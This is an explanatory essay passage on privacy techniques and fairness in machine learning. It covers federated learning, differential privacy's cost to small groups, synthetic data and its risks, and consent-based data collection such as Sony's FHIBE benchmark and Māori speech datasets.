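Federated learning suits hospitals because they hold sensitive records they often can't share. *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) simulated it with records from four hospitals, using a variant that helps keep each hospital's model close to the shared one. Accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points at the largest hospital, which had 242 patients, and by 8.4 points at the smallest, which had 98. The spread in accuracy between hospitals fell by more than half. With so few patients, some of these differences may be due to chance. The results are also broken down only by hospital, so they don't show whether, for example, women gained as much as men.

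Benchmarks are starting to report results by demographic group, but they are not working deployments. *FairFedMed* (2025) scores federated medical-imaging models by patients' race, ethnicity, gender and language. *Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance* (2025) divides census records among five clients, and Native American women make up 0.3% to 0.4% of each client's records. A client with 5,000 records would have records from 15 to 20 such women, too few to measure its own error rate on the group.

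Pooling data does not reliably help every group. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) combined hospital records from different sources, without federated learning, to predict which patients would die in hospital. The effects varied widely between racial groups. In one case, performance for Hispanic patients fell by more than it rose for any other group. Hospitals that join a federation should therefore check the results for each group.

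### The people are still recorded

Federated learning changes who holds the data, but the data still exist. If British police forces used it to train face recognition on custody photographs, no force would need to send its pictures to a central developer. But everyone in those pictures would still be in a police database, and the police could still use the improved software on anyone.

Federated learning is more useful when people already keep the data for their own purposes, as with messages on a phone. The developer then doesn't have to create a new collection that someone could copy, as academics copied Ricanek's videos of transgender people. But if a group's members have too few examples on their devices, someone still has to record more.

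### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy concerns what a calculation reveals about the people in its data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

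$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, adding or changing your record can make any result at most $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as likely. Someone who sees the result therefore learns little about whether you were in the data. The number $\delta$, which is normally tiny, allows for rare exceptions.

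Differential privacy protects individuals but does little to hide facts about a group. In 1942, for example, the US Census Bureau produced counts of Japanese Americans by neighbourhood. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the bureau could have met the standard with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ by adding noise that typically moved each count by about two people. The army could have used the noisy counts almost as easily as the exact ones.

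### Why the noise costs small groups more

Suppose a developer publishes the proportion of a group that a model gets wrong. In a group of $n$ people, one person can change the proportion by $1/n$. The usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero, with scale

$$b = \frac{1}{n\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the Laplace noise has a scale of 0.0002 for a group of 10,000 people and 0.04 for a group of 50. The noise stays within three times its scale about 95% of the time, so the published error rate is usually within 0.06 percentage points of the measured one for the large group, but only within 12 points for the small group. An error of that size would make the published figure almost useless if the small group's measured error rate were 5%.

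Such noise can also affect how public money is distributed. Slides by the computer scientist Ferdinando Fioretto describe a US programme that funds school districts based on how many children live in them. The programme distributed about $11.7 billion in 2021, and adding noise to the counts would leave some districts up to $42,000 short. Even noise that averages to zero can cause shortfalls, depending on the shape of the funding formula.

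### Training a model with differential privacy

Developers usually train private models with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each, meaning the change in parameters that would most quickly reduce the error on that example. It shrinks any gradient above a set size (clipping), sums the gradients, adds random noise, and uses the result to update the model.

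Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested how differentially private training (DP-SGD) affects a small group, using images of handwritten digits. They kept only 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on the 8s and 99% on the 2s. With DP-SGD, accuracy was 77% on the 8s and 98% on the 2s. Accuracy on the 8s fell this much even though the privacy guarantee was not strong, since with $\varepsilon$ at 6.23, one record could make a result about 500 times as likely.

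With either clipping or noise alone, accuracy on the 8s was 93%, so the loss of accuracy came mostly from combining them. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. The model was often wrong about these, so their gradients were large and clipping removed most of their influence. Noise about as large as the clipped gradients then obscured much of what remained, and more training did not close the gap.

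The same pattern appeared with people's data. Differential privacy reduced the accuracy of software that guesses sex more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones, in a test with 500 darker-skinned faces and 29,500 lighter-skinned ones. It also reduced the accuracy of software that classifies tweets as positive or negative more for tweets in African American English.

If a privacy technique makes a model worse on a small group, the obvious remedy is to record more members of that group, so the technique may not reduce the need for surveillance. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also point out that developers cannot simply combine DP-SGD with oversampling or extra weight for scarce examples, because the method's privacy calculation assumes a limit on each example's influence.

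Small groups don't always lose more accuracy than larger ones under differential privacy. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) finds exceptions in two datasets about people and suggests that the loss depends on the type of model and the complexity of each group's data, as well as the group's size.

### Why accurate models memorise rare examples

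Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why rare examples and privacy conflict. He measures how far a learning algorithm $A$ memorises the label $y_i$ of example $x_i$ in a dataset $S$ by comparing models trained with and without that example:

$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i].$$

Here $h$ is the trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without example $i$. A value near 1 means the model gets example $i$ right only because it was in the training data.

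A collection of bird photographs may include just one picture of a certain species from a certain angle. If similar pictures turn up fairly regularly in future, remembering its label will prevent errors, but the model may never see another like it. An algorithm can't tell from one picture which will happen, so to be as accurate as possible it has to memorise both the useful examples and the useless ones. When there are many rare kinds, as there often are in images and text, failing to memorise them substantially reduces accuracy. In one of Feldman's examples, with 50,000 pictures and 50,000 possible kinds, about 17% of the pictures are the only one of their kind. An algorithm that fails to fit them has an error rate roughly 7 percentage points higher than the best possible one.

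Differential privacy with a small $\varepsilon$ prevents this memorisation because it limits how much one record can change the model. Feldman calculates the resulting loss of accuracy for two equally varied groups, one with 50,000 examples and the other with 10,000. Halving the maximum memorisation lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and about 3.5 for the smaller one. If the groups are the same size but one is more varied, that group loses about twice as much accuracy as the other.

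The theorem depends on a simplified model of data, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how well such results apply to more typical datasets. But memorisation may have benefits that Feldman did not consider. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that it can help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

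Models can also expose people by memorising their records. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) planted a test record in a dataset of coloured digits and used the trained model to estimate how much the record leaked, expressed as a minimum value of $\varepsilon$. The estimate was 0.043 when the record belonged to a majority group and 1.145 when it belonged to a minority group. The paper's defence removes risky records from training, but it removed minority records more often, which made the model less accurate for minority groups.

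### Fairness constraints can make leaks worse

Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, studied how forcing a model to have similar error rates across groups affects privacy. They measured leaks with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether someone's record was in the training data. Models usually make smaller errors on records they were trained on, so the attacker guesses "member" when the error is below some threshold. Membership alone can be sensitive, because being in a training set of criminal records, for example, implies that the person has one.

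Chang and Shokri generated 2,500 artificial records, about 2% of which belonged to a disadvantaged subgroup. On an ordinary model, the attack was right 61.8% of the time for that subgroup, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The fairness constraint raised this to 69.2%. For one especially exposed record, it rose from 63% to 93%. The other subgroups' risks hardly changed. (The attacker used the best possible threshold for each subgroup, so a real one would probably do somewhat worse.)

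The subgroup lost this privacy without getting the full benefit of the constraint. The constraint removed almost the entire gap in error rates on the training data, but on new data it only reduced the gap from 43 to 27.5 percentage points. Each training set contained only about 25 of the subgroup's records, and the model had partly memorised them instead of learning a pattern that worked for other members. More records would probably have reduced the leak, which is another reason a developer might want to record more of the group.

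### What the impossibility results assume

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that the two can be strictly incompatible. Their result covers algorithms that satisfy pure differential privacy ($\delta = 0$) and must always produce a model with exactly equal error rates of a given kind across groups. They claim that such an algorithm can do no better than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer, even if it has the whole population's data.

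Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in their proof and proved a stronger version, which covers approximate fairness too. The argument has two steps:

1. Under pure differential privacy, if an algorithm could produce a certain model from one dataset, it must have some chance of producing that model from a slightly different one. By changing the data a little at a time, one can reach any other dataset, so the algorithm must have some chance of producing the model from every dataset.
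2. The model must therefore be fair for every possible population. Suppose it rejects some minority loan applicants and accepts some majority ones. One can imagine a population where most of those minority applicants would repay and most of those majority applicants would not, and there the model is unfair. Only a constant classifier escapes this.

The argument rests on very demanding assumptions and fails if there is even a tiny chance of an unfair model or a privacy failure. Cummings and colleagues themselves show that an algorithm can be private and approximately fair with high probability. *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications* (2024) presents a private method that cannot guarantee exact parity between groups, but the upper bound on the expected gap shrinks as the amount of data grows.

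Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, drop both assumptions. They allow a small positive $\delta$ and measure how unfair a model is instead of requiring it always to be fair, but they assume that minorities consist of many tiny subpopulations, most of which appear in the data rarely or never. They consider private algorithms with $\varepsilon$ below 1.11 that make no mistakes on any subpopulation seen more than once. For some such populations, an algorithm like this can have an overall error rate below 2.5% while its error rate on the minority is at least 50 percentage points higher. Very strict privacy can narrow the gap, but only by making the model inaccurate for everyone.

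This result is a better guide to practice than the earlier theorem, though it still shows only that such populations exist. Sanyal and colleagues also divided a collection of celebrity photographs into small subpopulations in two ways. The subpopulations were similar in size under both divisions, but private training greatly widened the accuracy gap under only one.

### Can better methods reduce the cost?

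Some of the damage comes from how developers use DP-SGD. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that private training need not hurt some groups more than others if developers choose settings specifically for it. In methods that adjust the clipping limit during training, the limit can fall as the model learns the common examples and their gradients shrink, which cuts more from the gradients of rare examples. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a minimum for the limit, which significantly improved accuracy on the worst-served class.

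Jagielski and colleagues found in *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2019) that the trade-offs between privacy, fairness and accuracy can be milder if a model may use someone's group membership when it makes a prediction. But every loan applicant, for example, would then have to disclose their group or let the lender guess it.

Some recent results are discouraging. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) combined differential privacy with five methods for making models fairer, using data on US criminal defendants. One underrepresented subgroup met the paper's privacy standard under only one of the five methods at $\varepsilon = 3$ and under none at $\varepsilon = 5$, while the other subgroups stayed protected. Accuracy for that subgroup also fell by up to 49%. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found a similar problem in private synthetic data when it modelled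 each group separately under strong privacy.

In *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, Watson (2026) describes the choice as a three-way trade-off between privacy, usefulness and fairness. Feldman suggests that developers could set different privacy parameters for different groups if the gain in accuracy justifies the added risk. A small group would then get a more accurate model but weaker privacy, which is a bad trade for people who have the most to fear from being identified.

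## Can synthetic data stand in for real people?

Federated learning and differential privacy both start with records of real people. Synthetic data are artificial records that a computer generates to resemble real ones, so they might let a developer record fewer people. That depends on where the computer gets its information about the group.

### Where the information comes from

Some generators learn only from the records a developer already has. A simple one, SMOTE, creates a new record partway between two similar real ones. Given a 40-year-old patient with a blood pressure of 120 and a 50-year-old with 140, it might add an artificial 45-year-old with 130. Neural networks can do something similar with images and medical histories. But all the information about the group comes from its few recorded members. If none of them had a certain form of a disease, the artificial patients are unlikely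 to have it either.

Other generators add information from outside a developer's own data. A hospital with few X-rays of Asian patients could use a generator trained on other hospitals' X-rays, which might supply information about Asian patients that its own records lack. The other hospitals still had to record those patients, but sharing one collection among many developers can reduce how much data each has to collect.

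A simulation follows rules that a programmer wrote, so in principle it needs no personal records. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, point out that this works well when people know the rules, as in the game of Go. Rules about people are much less certain. Their example is Amazon's experimental hiring software, which learned from mostly male CVs to rate women lower. To correct it with simulated CVs, Amazon would have had to know what the CVs of successful women look like. The women it had already hired might be a poor guide, because biased hiring had selected them.

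### When artificial examples help a model

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, analyse three jobs that people give to synthetic data: sharing a dataset without exposing anyone in it, improving a model's training data, and making a statistical estimate more precise. The second job matters most for closing a performance gap. A developer trains one model on real data alone, with parameters $\theta_{\text{base}}$, and another on real and synthetic data together, with parameters $\theta_{\text{aug}}$. The synthetic data help if

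$$L_Q(\theta_{\text{aug}}) < L_Q(\theta_{\text{base}}),$$

where $L_Q$ is the model's average error on $Q$, the people it will be used on.

For this to happen systematically, the generator needs relevant information about those people that the real training data lack. A generator that learns only from the same training data can still make a model less sensitive to the quirks of individual examples, but it can't add information about people who are missing. Kulynych and colleagues cite studies in which such generators improved only modestly, if at all, on SMOTE or on repeating the scarce examples. They think claims that this kind of synthetic data makes a dataset more representative are probably overstated.

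The developer also needs real examples to test whether the error fell. A shortage of real examples is usually why the developer wanted synthetic ones, but Kulynych and colleagues note that testing may take only hundreds of examples where training takes thousands. In the earlier example of a group of 20,000 people, halving one part of the training error took 3,000 new examples, while a rough test took about 200. If synthetic data could replace the 3,000, the developer would need to record 1% of the group for the test instead of another 15% for training.

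### How many synthetic examples each group should get

Suppose a model looks for a disease in two groups, A and B. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) measures unfairness as the difference between the proportions of sick patients the model detects in each group. It shows that a gap can arise because group B is smaller or has a lower proportion of sick members. Either way, the model mostly fits the other patients and may miss sick people in group B.

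An obvious remedy is full balancing. The developer sorts patients into four cells (sick and healthy people in each group) and adds synthetic patients until every cell is as big as the biggest. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this narrows the gap by at least

$$G - C\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \sum_c s_c\, \varepsilon_c.$$

Here $G$ is the benefit of balancing with perfect synthetic data and $C$ is a constant. The error $\varepsilon_c$ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the synthetic patients in cell $c$ differ from real ones, and $s_c$ is the share of the balanced dataset made up of those synthetic patients. Because of the square root, even a small error can add a sizable penalty, and halving the penalty requires a generator with a quarter of the error. The penalty is likely to be worst for scarce groups, because a generator will often be least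 accurate for the smallest cell, which is also where full balancing adds the most patients.

Ma and colleagues therefore propose choosing the amounts by trial and error. Their method starts with no synthetic records and repeatedly tries changing the amount in one cell. It keeps the change that most reduces the gap on held-out real records, as long as accuracy is no more than about a point lower than without synthetic records. They tested it on simulated data with 3,000 "healthy" members of each group, 2,000 "sick" members of group A, and 1,000 "sick" members of group B. The table also includes reweighting, which creates no records.

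| Method | Gap in detection (percentage points) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28.0 | 61.9 |
| Full balancing, reweighting | 23.6 | 73.5 |
| Full balancing, SMOTE | 21.4 | 75.6 |
| Chosen by trial, reweighting | 16.7 | 73.1 |
| Chosen by trial, SMOTE | 14.5 | 75.3 |

Choosing the amounts well narrowed the gap by about 7 points, whereas using synthetic records instead of reweighting narrowed it by only about 2. This fits the theory, in which perfect synthetic data and reweighting are equivalent when real data are unlimited. In practice, synthetic data can do better by filling sparse parts of a small dataset or adding outside knowledge. But when Ma and colleagues cut the scarce group or cell to a few dozen records, the results became unstable. Even perfect balancing can leave a gap if sick people in group B look different from sick people in group A.

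### Results on medical images

The best evidence that synthetic data can narrow gaps between groups comes from medicine. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on medical images, including some that no expert had labelled with a diagnosis. They then used the generators to produce equal numbers of images for each group and added these to the real training data.

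For skin conditions, the labelled images came from the United States, and the generator also learned from unlabelled images from Australia and Colombia. In one test, the researchers kept at most 100 training images of the scarcer sex. Synthetic images increased the proportion of high-risk conditions detected by 27.3% on patients similar to those in the training data and by 63.5% on patients from elsewhere, compared with ordinary training. For chest X-rays from a different source than the training data, the gap between the sexes fell by 44.6%.

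Kulynych and colleagues attribute the success of this approach to outside information. That explanation fits the skin images well but the X-rays less well, because the generator appears to have learned from the same 201,055 X-rays as the diagnostic model. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training on more varied versions of the same information. In a third test, on lymph node images, synthetic images with randomly altered colours improved accuracy at a new hospital by 48.5% over the plainest model, but by only 3.2% over a model whose real training images had the same colour changes. So a developer should first try simpler methods, such as altering the colours of real images. Ktena and colleagues do not offer their method as a replacement for collecting representative data.

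*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, a later study by Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), created far more images. The researchers used about 68,000 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital to adapt Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, to produce X-rays from written descriptions of a patient's age, sex, race and condition. They generated 565,154 synthetic X-rays, including 97,903 meant to represent Asian patients, about 40 times the 2,452 real ones in the training data.

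Training a diagnostic model on the synthetic images first and then on real ones gave the best results. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with a condition above one without it. The table shows the gap in AUROC between the best-served and worst-served groups.

| Test dataset | Groups defined by | Gap, real images only | Gap, synthetic images first |
|---|---|---|---|
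| MIMIC (the Boston hospital) | Sex and race | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| CheXpert | Sex and race | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| MIMIC | Sex and age | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| CheXpert | Sex and age | 0.114 | 0.085 |
| NIH | Sex and age | 0.210 | 0.168 |
| PadChest | Sex and age | 0.295 | 0.315 |

The fall from 0.051 to 0.038 on CheXpert is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.027 to 0.075 before, 0.021 to 0.055 after). The racial gap at the Boston hospital did not change, and the age gap on PadChest grew. Results were more consistent for the gap in how often the model wrongly declared a patient healthy, which fell in every comparison, by 19.3% on average. The model also became more accurate for almost every group. At the Boston hospital, Asian women were the only group defined by sex and race that did not improve significantly, even though the generator had multiplied the X-rays of Asian patients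 more than anyone else's.

After training on synthetic images, a model needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match one trained on 66,000 real X-rays alone. The experiment still used just as many patients, because the generator had already learned from the full set. Any reduction in the number of people recorded would come later, if other hospitals used the published generator and collected fewer X-rays of their own for training.

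### The charge of diversity-washing

Whitney and Norman (2024) warn in *Real Risks of Fake Data* that synthetic data can make a dataset look diverse without representing the people it seems to include, which they call diversity-washing. One of them used Synthesis AI's software to create faces for testing face recognition. He asked for a random mix of races and got faces that were balanced by gender but mostly white, because the software lacked variants for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women.

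Their other example is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, a dataset of 100,000 artificial faces built from scans of 511 real people. Only 30 scans were of Black men, and even fewer were of Black women. Software can give those faces new hair, clothes and expressions, but it can't supply the facial shapes of Black people whom nobody scanned. Kulynych and colleagues cite a warning that synthetic data may produce "caricatures" of minority groups. Generators can also exaggerate a bias in their training data. Cofone and colleagues describe one that learned from pictures of engineering professors and produced images of professors who were even more often male and light-skinned than the real ones.

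Synthetic data with the right proportion of each group may still be a poor substitute for data from real people. In *MedEqualizer*, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three generators on intensive-care records. All three gave many combinations of age, race and sex the wrong share of the synthetic patients. The researchers then added artificial records for every combination with fewer than 150 real patients and retrained the generators. For one generator, the number of severely underrepresented combinations fell from 25 to 12. This result measures only how many synthetic patients carry each label, not whether they resemble real patients in those groups or whether a diagnostic model would learn anything useful from them.

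The X-ray study is partly open to the same criticism. Its software kept an image only if another model recognised the requested race, which might favour images that look typical of that race over the full range of real patients. However, Moroianu and colleagues tested their diagnostic models on real patients, so a balanced training set can't have created a false appearance of improvement. Whitney and Norman's criticism therefore applies to developers who cite the make-up of their training data as proof of fairness, and much less to those who publish error rates for real people.

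Synthetic test examples are a poor substitute for that final check. Suppose a developer has 50 real test examples from a group, each from a different person, and the model gets 3 wrong. The error rate is 6%, with a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points. If a generator makes 5,000 synthetic examples from those 50, the usual formula gives a margin of 0.7 points, but the developer still has information about only 50 people. Outside information might improve the estimate, but Kulynych and colleagues point out that the developer has no known right answer to check the estimate against in this kind of problem.

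Testing a model in one place may not be enough either. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that models made fair on one dataset did not stay fair on data from elsewhere. EU law allows developers to use sensitive data to check for bias only if synthetic or other data would not be adequate. A developer who needs to know a model's real error rate can often meet that condition.

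### What synthetic records reveal about real people

An artificial patient has no name or address, so it is tempting to assume that sharing artificial patients exposes nobody. Kulynych and colleagues explain why this is wrong. Let $S$ be the real dataset and $\tilde{S}$ the synthetic dataset that a generator makes from it. A researcher who receives $\tilde{S}$ wants every analysis $f$ to give about the same answer as on the real data:

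$$f(S) \approx f(\tilde{S}).$$

Privacy requires that nobody can tell from $\tilde{S}$ whether a particular person's record was in $S$, which is roughly what differential privacy guarantees. Privacy conflicts with accuracy when the researcher wants accurate answers to many questions. Suppose someone knows how many of 500 patients have HIV, and how many of the 499 other than Maria do. Subtracting one count from the other reveals whether Maria has HIV. Slightly inaccurate answers would prevent this attack, but each answer still rules out some possible datasets. After enough questions, the datasets that remain agree about most of the patients. The number of questions needed can be roughly proportional to the number of patients. Using synthetic records doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can calculate the answers from them.

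A synthetic dataset can therefore be both useful and private only if its makers decide in advance which analyses it should support. The US Census Bureau did this in 2020, after attacks on its 2010 publications reconstructed people's answers. It used differential privacy to produce artificial census records that preserve selected statistics, such as the population counts used to draw electoral districts. This approach is much less suited to the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health records, because researchers will choose their analyses later.

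People with unusual records are the most exposed. *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020) found that without explicit privacy protection, an attacker who sees only the synthetic data can infer with high confidence that an outlier was in the original data. Adding differential privacy protected outliers but made the data significantly less useful, and it was impossible to predict which patterns would survive. Some software that was supposed to provide differential privacy also failed to do so. *Synthetic Data – What, Why and How?* (Jordon and colleagues, 2022) summarises the results as showing that the generators were either vulnerable to this attack or, for a range of analyses, less accurate than methods that don't use synthetic data.

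Correcting a performance gap can make this exposure worse. Cofone and colleagues note that when a generator expands a small minority, the synthetic people may resemble the few real ones closely enough to identify them. Two of the generators that Salarian and colleagues used needed a separate model for each scarce combination of age, race and sex, so each model learned from fewer than 150 patients. Moroianu and colleagues call for more research on how to prevent generators from memorising patients in ways that make them identifiable.

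### The charge of circumventing consent

Whitney and Norman also object that synthetic data let developers avoid asking people for permission. They worry mainly about enforcement in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive people about how they collect or use data. In settlements, it has required companies to delete the data and any models trained on them. The threat of losing a valuable model deters companies much more than a small fine does.

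Synthetic data can weaken this threat. If a company trains a model on artificial faces, investigators must trace those faces back through a generator, and perhaps several altered datasets, to find out whether anyone was deceived. Whitney and Norman discuss the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose biased face-recognition system wrongly marked people as likely criminals. The system was trained on shop camera footage of people who had not consented. If Rite Aid had used synthetic faces, the FTC could have relied only on its power over unfair practices, and courts have hardly tested the limits of that power in such cases.

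Patients would find it hard to withdraw their data from a medical image generator once it has been published. Moroianu and colleagues trained a generator on X-rays taken for patients' own care, then published it along with its images. Deleting a patient's original X-ray would not remove its influence from the copies other people have downloaded. This reuse is easier to defend than it would be for a police system, because these patients benefit if diagnosis improves for people like them, but benefiting from it does not mean they consented to it.

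On the other hand, synthetic data could make consent easier to get. A developer can explain a project to 511 people and pay them properly, which is impossible with a million strangers' photographs from the internet. Whitney and Norman call the consent behind commercial face generators ambiguous at best, but companies could fix this by changing how they recruit people for scans. The harder problem, as with CloudWalk's software, is that someone can use the finished system on people who never volunteered. Cofone and colleagues point out that even hiring software trained entirely on simulated CVs would draw conclusions about real applicants from their real data.

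Whitney and Norman suggest that communities could create synthetic data to represent themselves, citing Indigenous groups that have resisted outsiders' categories and claimed control over their own data. A community could then decide which of its members to record, how to describe them and who may use the results. Some members would still have to supply the original data, and a few dozen volunteers might not represent the rest.

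## Does consent settle the matter?

Synthetic data and privacy techniques still depend on data from some real people, and the obvious way to get those data fairly is to ask. If people understand what they are agreeing to, can refuse and are well paid, it is hard to call the recording surveillance. Consent like this prevents much of the harm, so premise 3, that collecting the data harms the group, looks much weaker. But consent protects the people who give it better than it protects the rest of their group, and it works better for test data than for training data.

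### Sony's benchmark

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI published in November 2025, is probably the most careful attempt so far to collect pictures of people with their consent. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). Alice Xiang, who led the project, had earlier described the tension between privacy and fairness in her work on being "seen" and "mis-seen."

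FHIBE is a test set, and Sony forbids anyone to train a model on it, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang explained that the dataset includes people's demographic details, and that Sony did not want anyone to use them to train software that guesses race or gender. Developers can therefore use FHIBE to find that their model fails a group, but they usually have to get the data for a correction elsewhere.

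The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes the terms on which Sony recruited adults through data vendors. Before signing, people learned the range of pay, the purpose of the project, that their pictures would be public, and the possible misuses, such as deepfakes. Sony told the vendors not to reward participants for recruiting others and not to help them through the sign-up, since either could pressure people. The vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to people in the pictures was 12 times the applicable minimum.

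People can withdraw at any time and keep the money. Sony then has 30 days to publish a new version of the dataset without their pictures and email everyone who has the old version, asking them to delete it. It won't keep anyone's data for more than 20 years.

### What the images cost

The vendors charged about $308,500 for 28,703 images, and fixed costs such as legal advice and quality checks came to about $450,000. Sony published only 36% of the images, so each published image cost roughly $74, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Sony rejected 5,855 images, a fifth of the total, because of problems with consent or copyright forms.

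A larger collection would spread the fixed costs, but the vendors' charges alone came to about $30 per published image. At that rate, a million images would cost $30 million. The 2 billion examples used to train some models that match pictures to text would cost $60 billion, although many of those pictures don't show people. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to collect data this way at the scale needed to train the best models.

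Closing one group's gap may take far fewer photographs. If 3,000 more were enough, they would cost about $90,000 plus fixed costs, so expense is a poor excuse for taking them without permission. But developers seldom record whether people agreed. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) examined the documentation of 114 datasets containing human voices and found that only a few covered consent or privacy. The largest datasets came mostly from the web.

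### What nine images can show

Xiang and colleagues sort the people in FHIBE into 1,234 groups by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. The median group has nine images. If a model makes no mistakes on nine images, its true error rate for that group could be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. Even that bound assumes the images show nine different people, but the main participants supplied about six pictures each. When they looked for the groups on which models performed best and worst, Xiang and colleagues excluded any with fewer than ten people.

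Even with consent, testing 200 people from each group, enough for a rough estimate, would take about 247,000 people, or 125 times as many as Sony recorded.

People in small groups are also easier to identify. Sony therefore published pronouns instead of gender identity, and released disability, pregnancy, height and weight only as totals. This protects participants, but an auditor can't use FHIBE to measure how often a model fails disabled people.

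Detailed records of a few willing people can sometimes remove the need to record many others. Three face-matching models were less accurate for people who use "she/her", and Xiang and colleagues traced this to those people's more varied hairstyles. They suggest making such a model robust to changes of hairstyle instead of collecting more training data from particular groups, a practice that can worsen the "hypervisibility" of marginalised people.

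### Where the people live

Lower-middle-income economies supplied 71.5% of FHIBE's images, and high-income ones supplied 11.5%. In COCO, a widely used collection of web photographs, an estimated 89% of images come from high-income economies. FHIBE is therefore good for testing models on people who are underrepresented in other datasets, but it is less useful for a developer selling to Black Europeans, for instance, because only 4.4% of its images come from Europe.

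The figure also means that most of the pictures come from places where the same payment is likely to matter more. Law may have contributed to the imbalance. Sony excluded residents of California, Illinois, Washington and Texas. The Speech Accessibility Project, which records people with disabilities that affect their speech, excludes residents of Illinois, Washington and Texas because of state privacy laws. The University of Illinois, which runs the project, therefore can't record people in its own state. Strict laws protect people from careless data collectors, but they can also lead the most careful ones to exclude them. To its credit, Sony gave all participants the same right to withdraw, even where local law doesn't require it.

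### Collections in which a community has some control

Sony decides who may use FHIBE. Three collections of speech give more of a role to the communities recorded, though to very different degrees.

| | Te Hiku Media | Howard University and Google | Speech Accessibility Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Māori | African American English | Speech affected by conditions such as Parkinson's disease |
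| Size | About 5,000 hours of training data | Over 600 hours, from 32 US states | 1,090 hours from about 1,130 people |
| Who controls access | Te Hiku, which answers to five tribes | Howard, but Google can also use the data | The University of Illinois; the companies that fund it get the data first |
| Change in word error rate | 27% to 10% | None reported at release | 17.8% to 8.1% in a competition |

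Te Hiku Media is a Māori radio station in northern New Zealand that also develops language software. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) reports that it collected more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. Its online platform holds about 1,000 hours of archive material featuring native speakers, some born in the late 19th century, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Later versions of the software used much more data, and *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports the fall in errors shown in the table. The developers also changed the type of model and added English and artificial audio, so the Māori recordings don't account for all the improvement.

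Te Hiku's control affected which errors counted as serious. One new version had a better word error rate but made errors when speakers from northern tribes pronounced "wh" as "h". It transcribed "whakamua", meaning "forward", as the meaningless "haka mua". A developer who looked only at the average error rate would probably have released this version, but Te Hiku's language specialists would not let the team do so. The team fixed the problem by adding about 90 hours of recordings with a lot of regional speech and over 500 hours of artificial audio that switches between languages.

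Te Hiku shares its tools under a guardianship licence based on Māori custom. The licence for its speech-processing service prohibits surveillance and tracking. But a licence has little effect on a company that takes recordings from elsewhere. Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model on 1,381 hours of Māori from the web. Te Hiku's staff objected in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). The Māori writer Taiuru argues that such licences often rest on European ideas of property, and he proposes five alternatives based on Te Hiku's licence.

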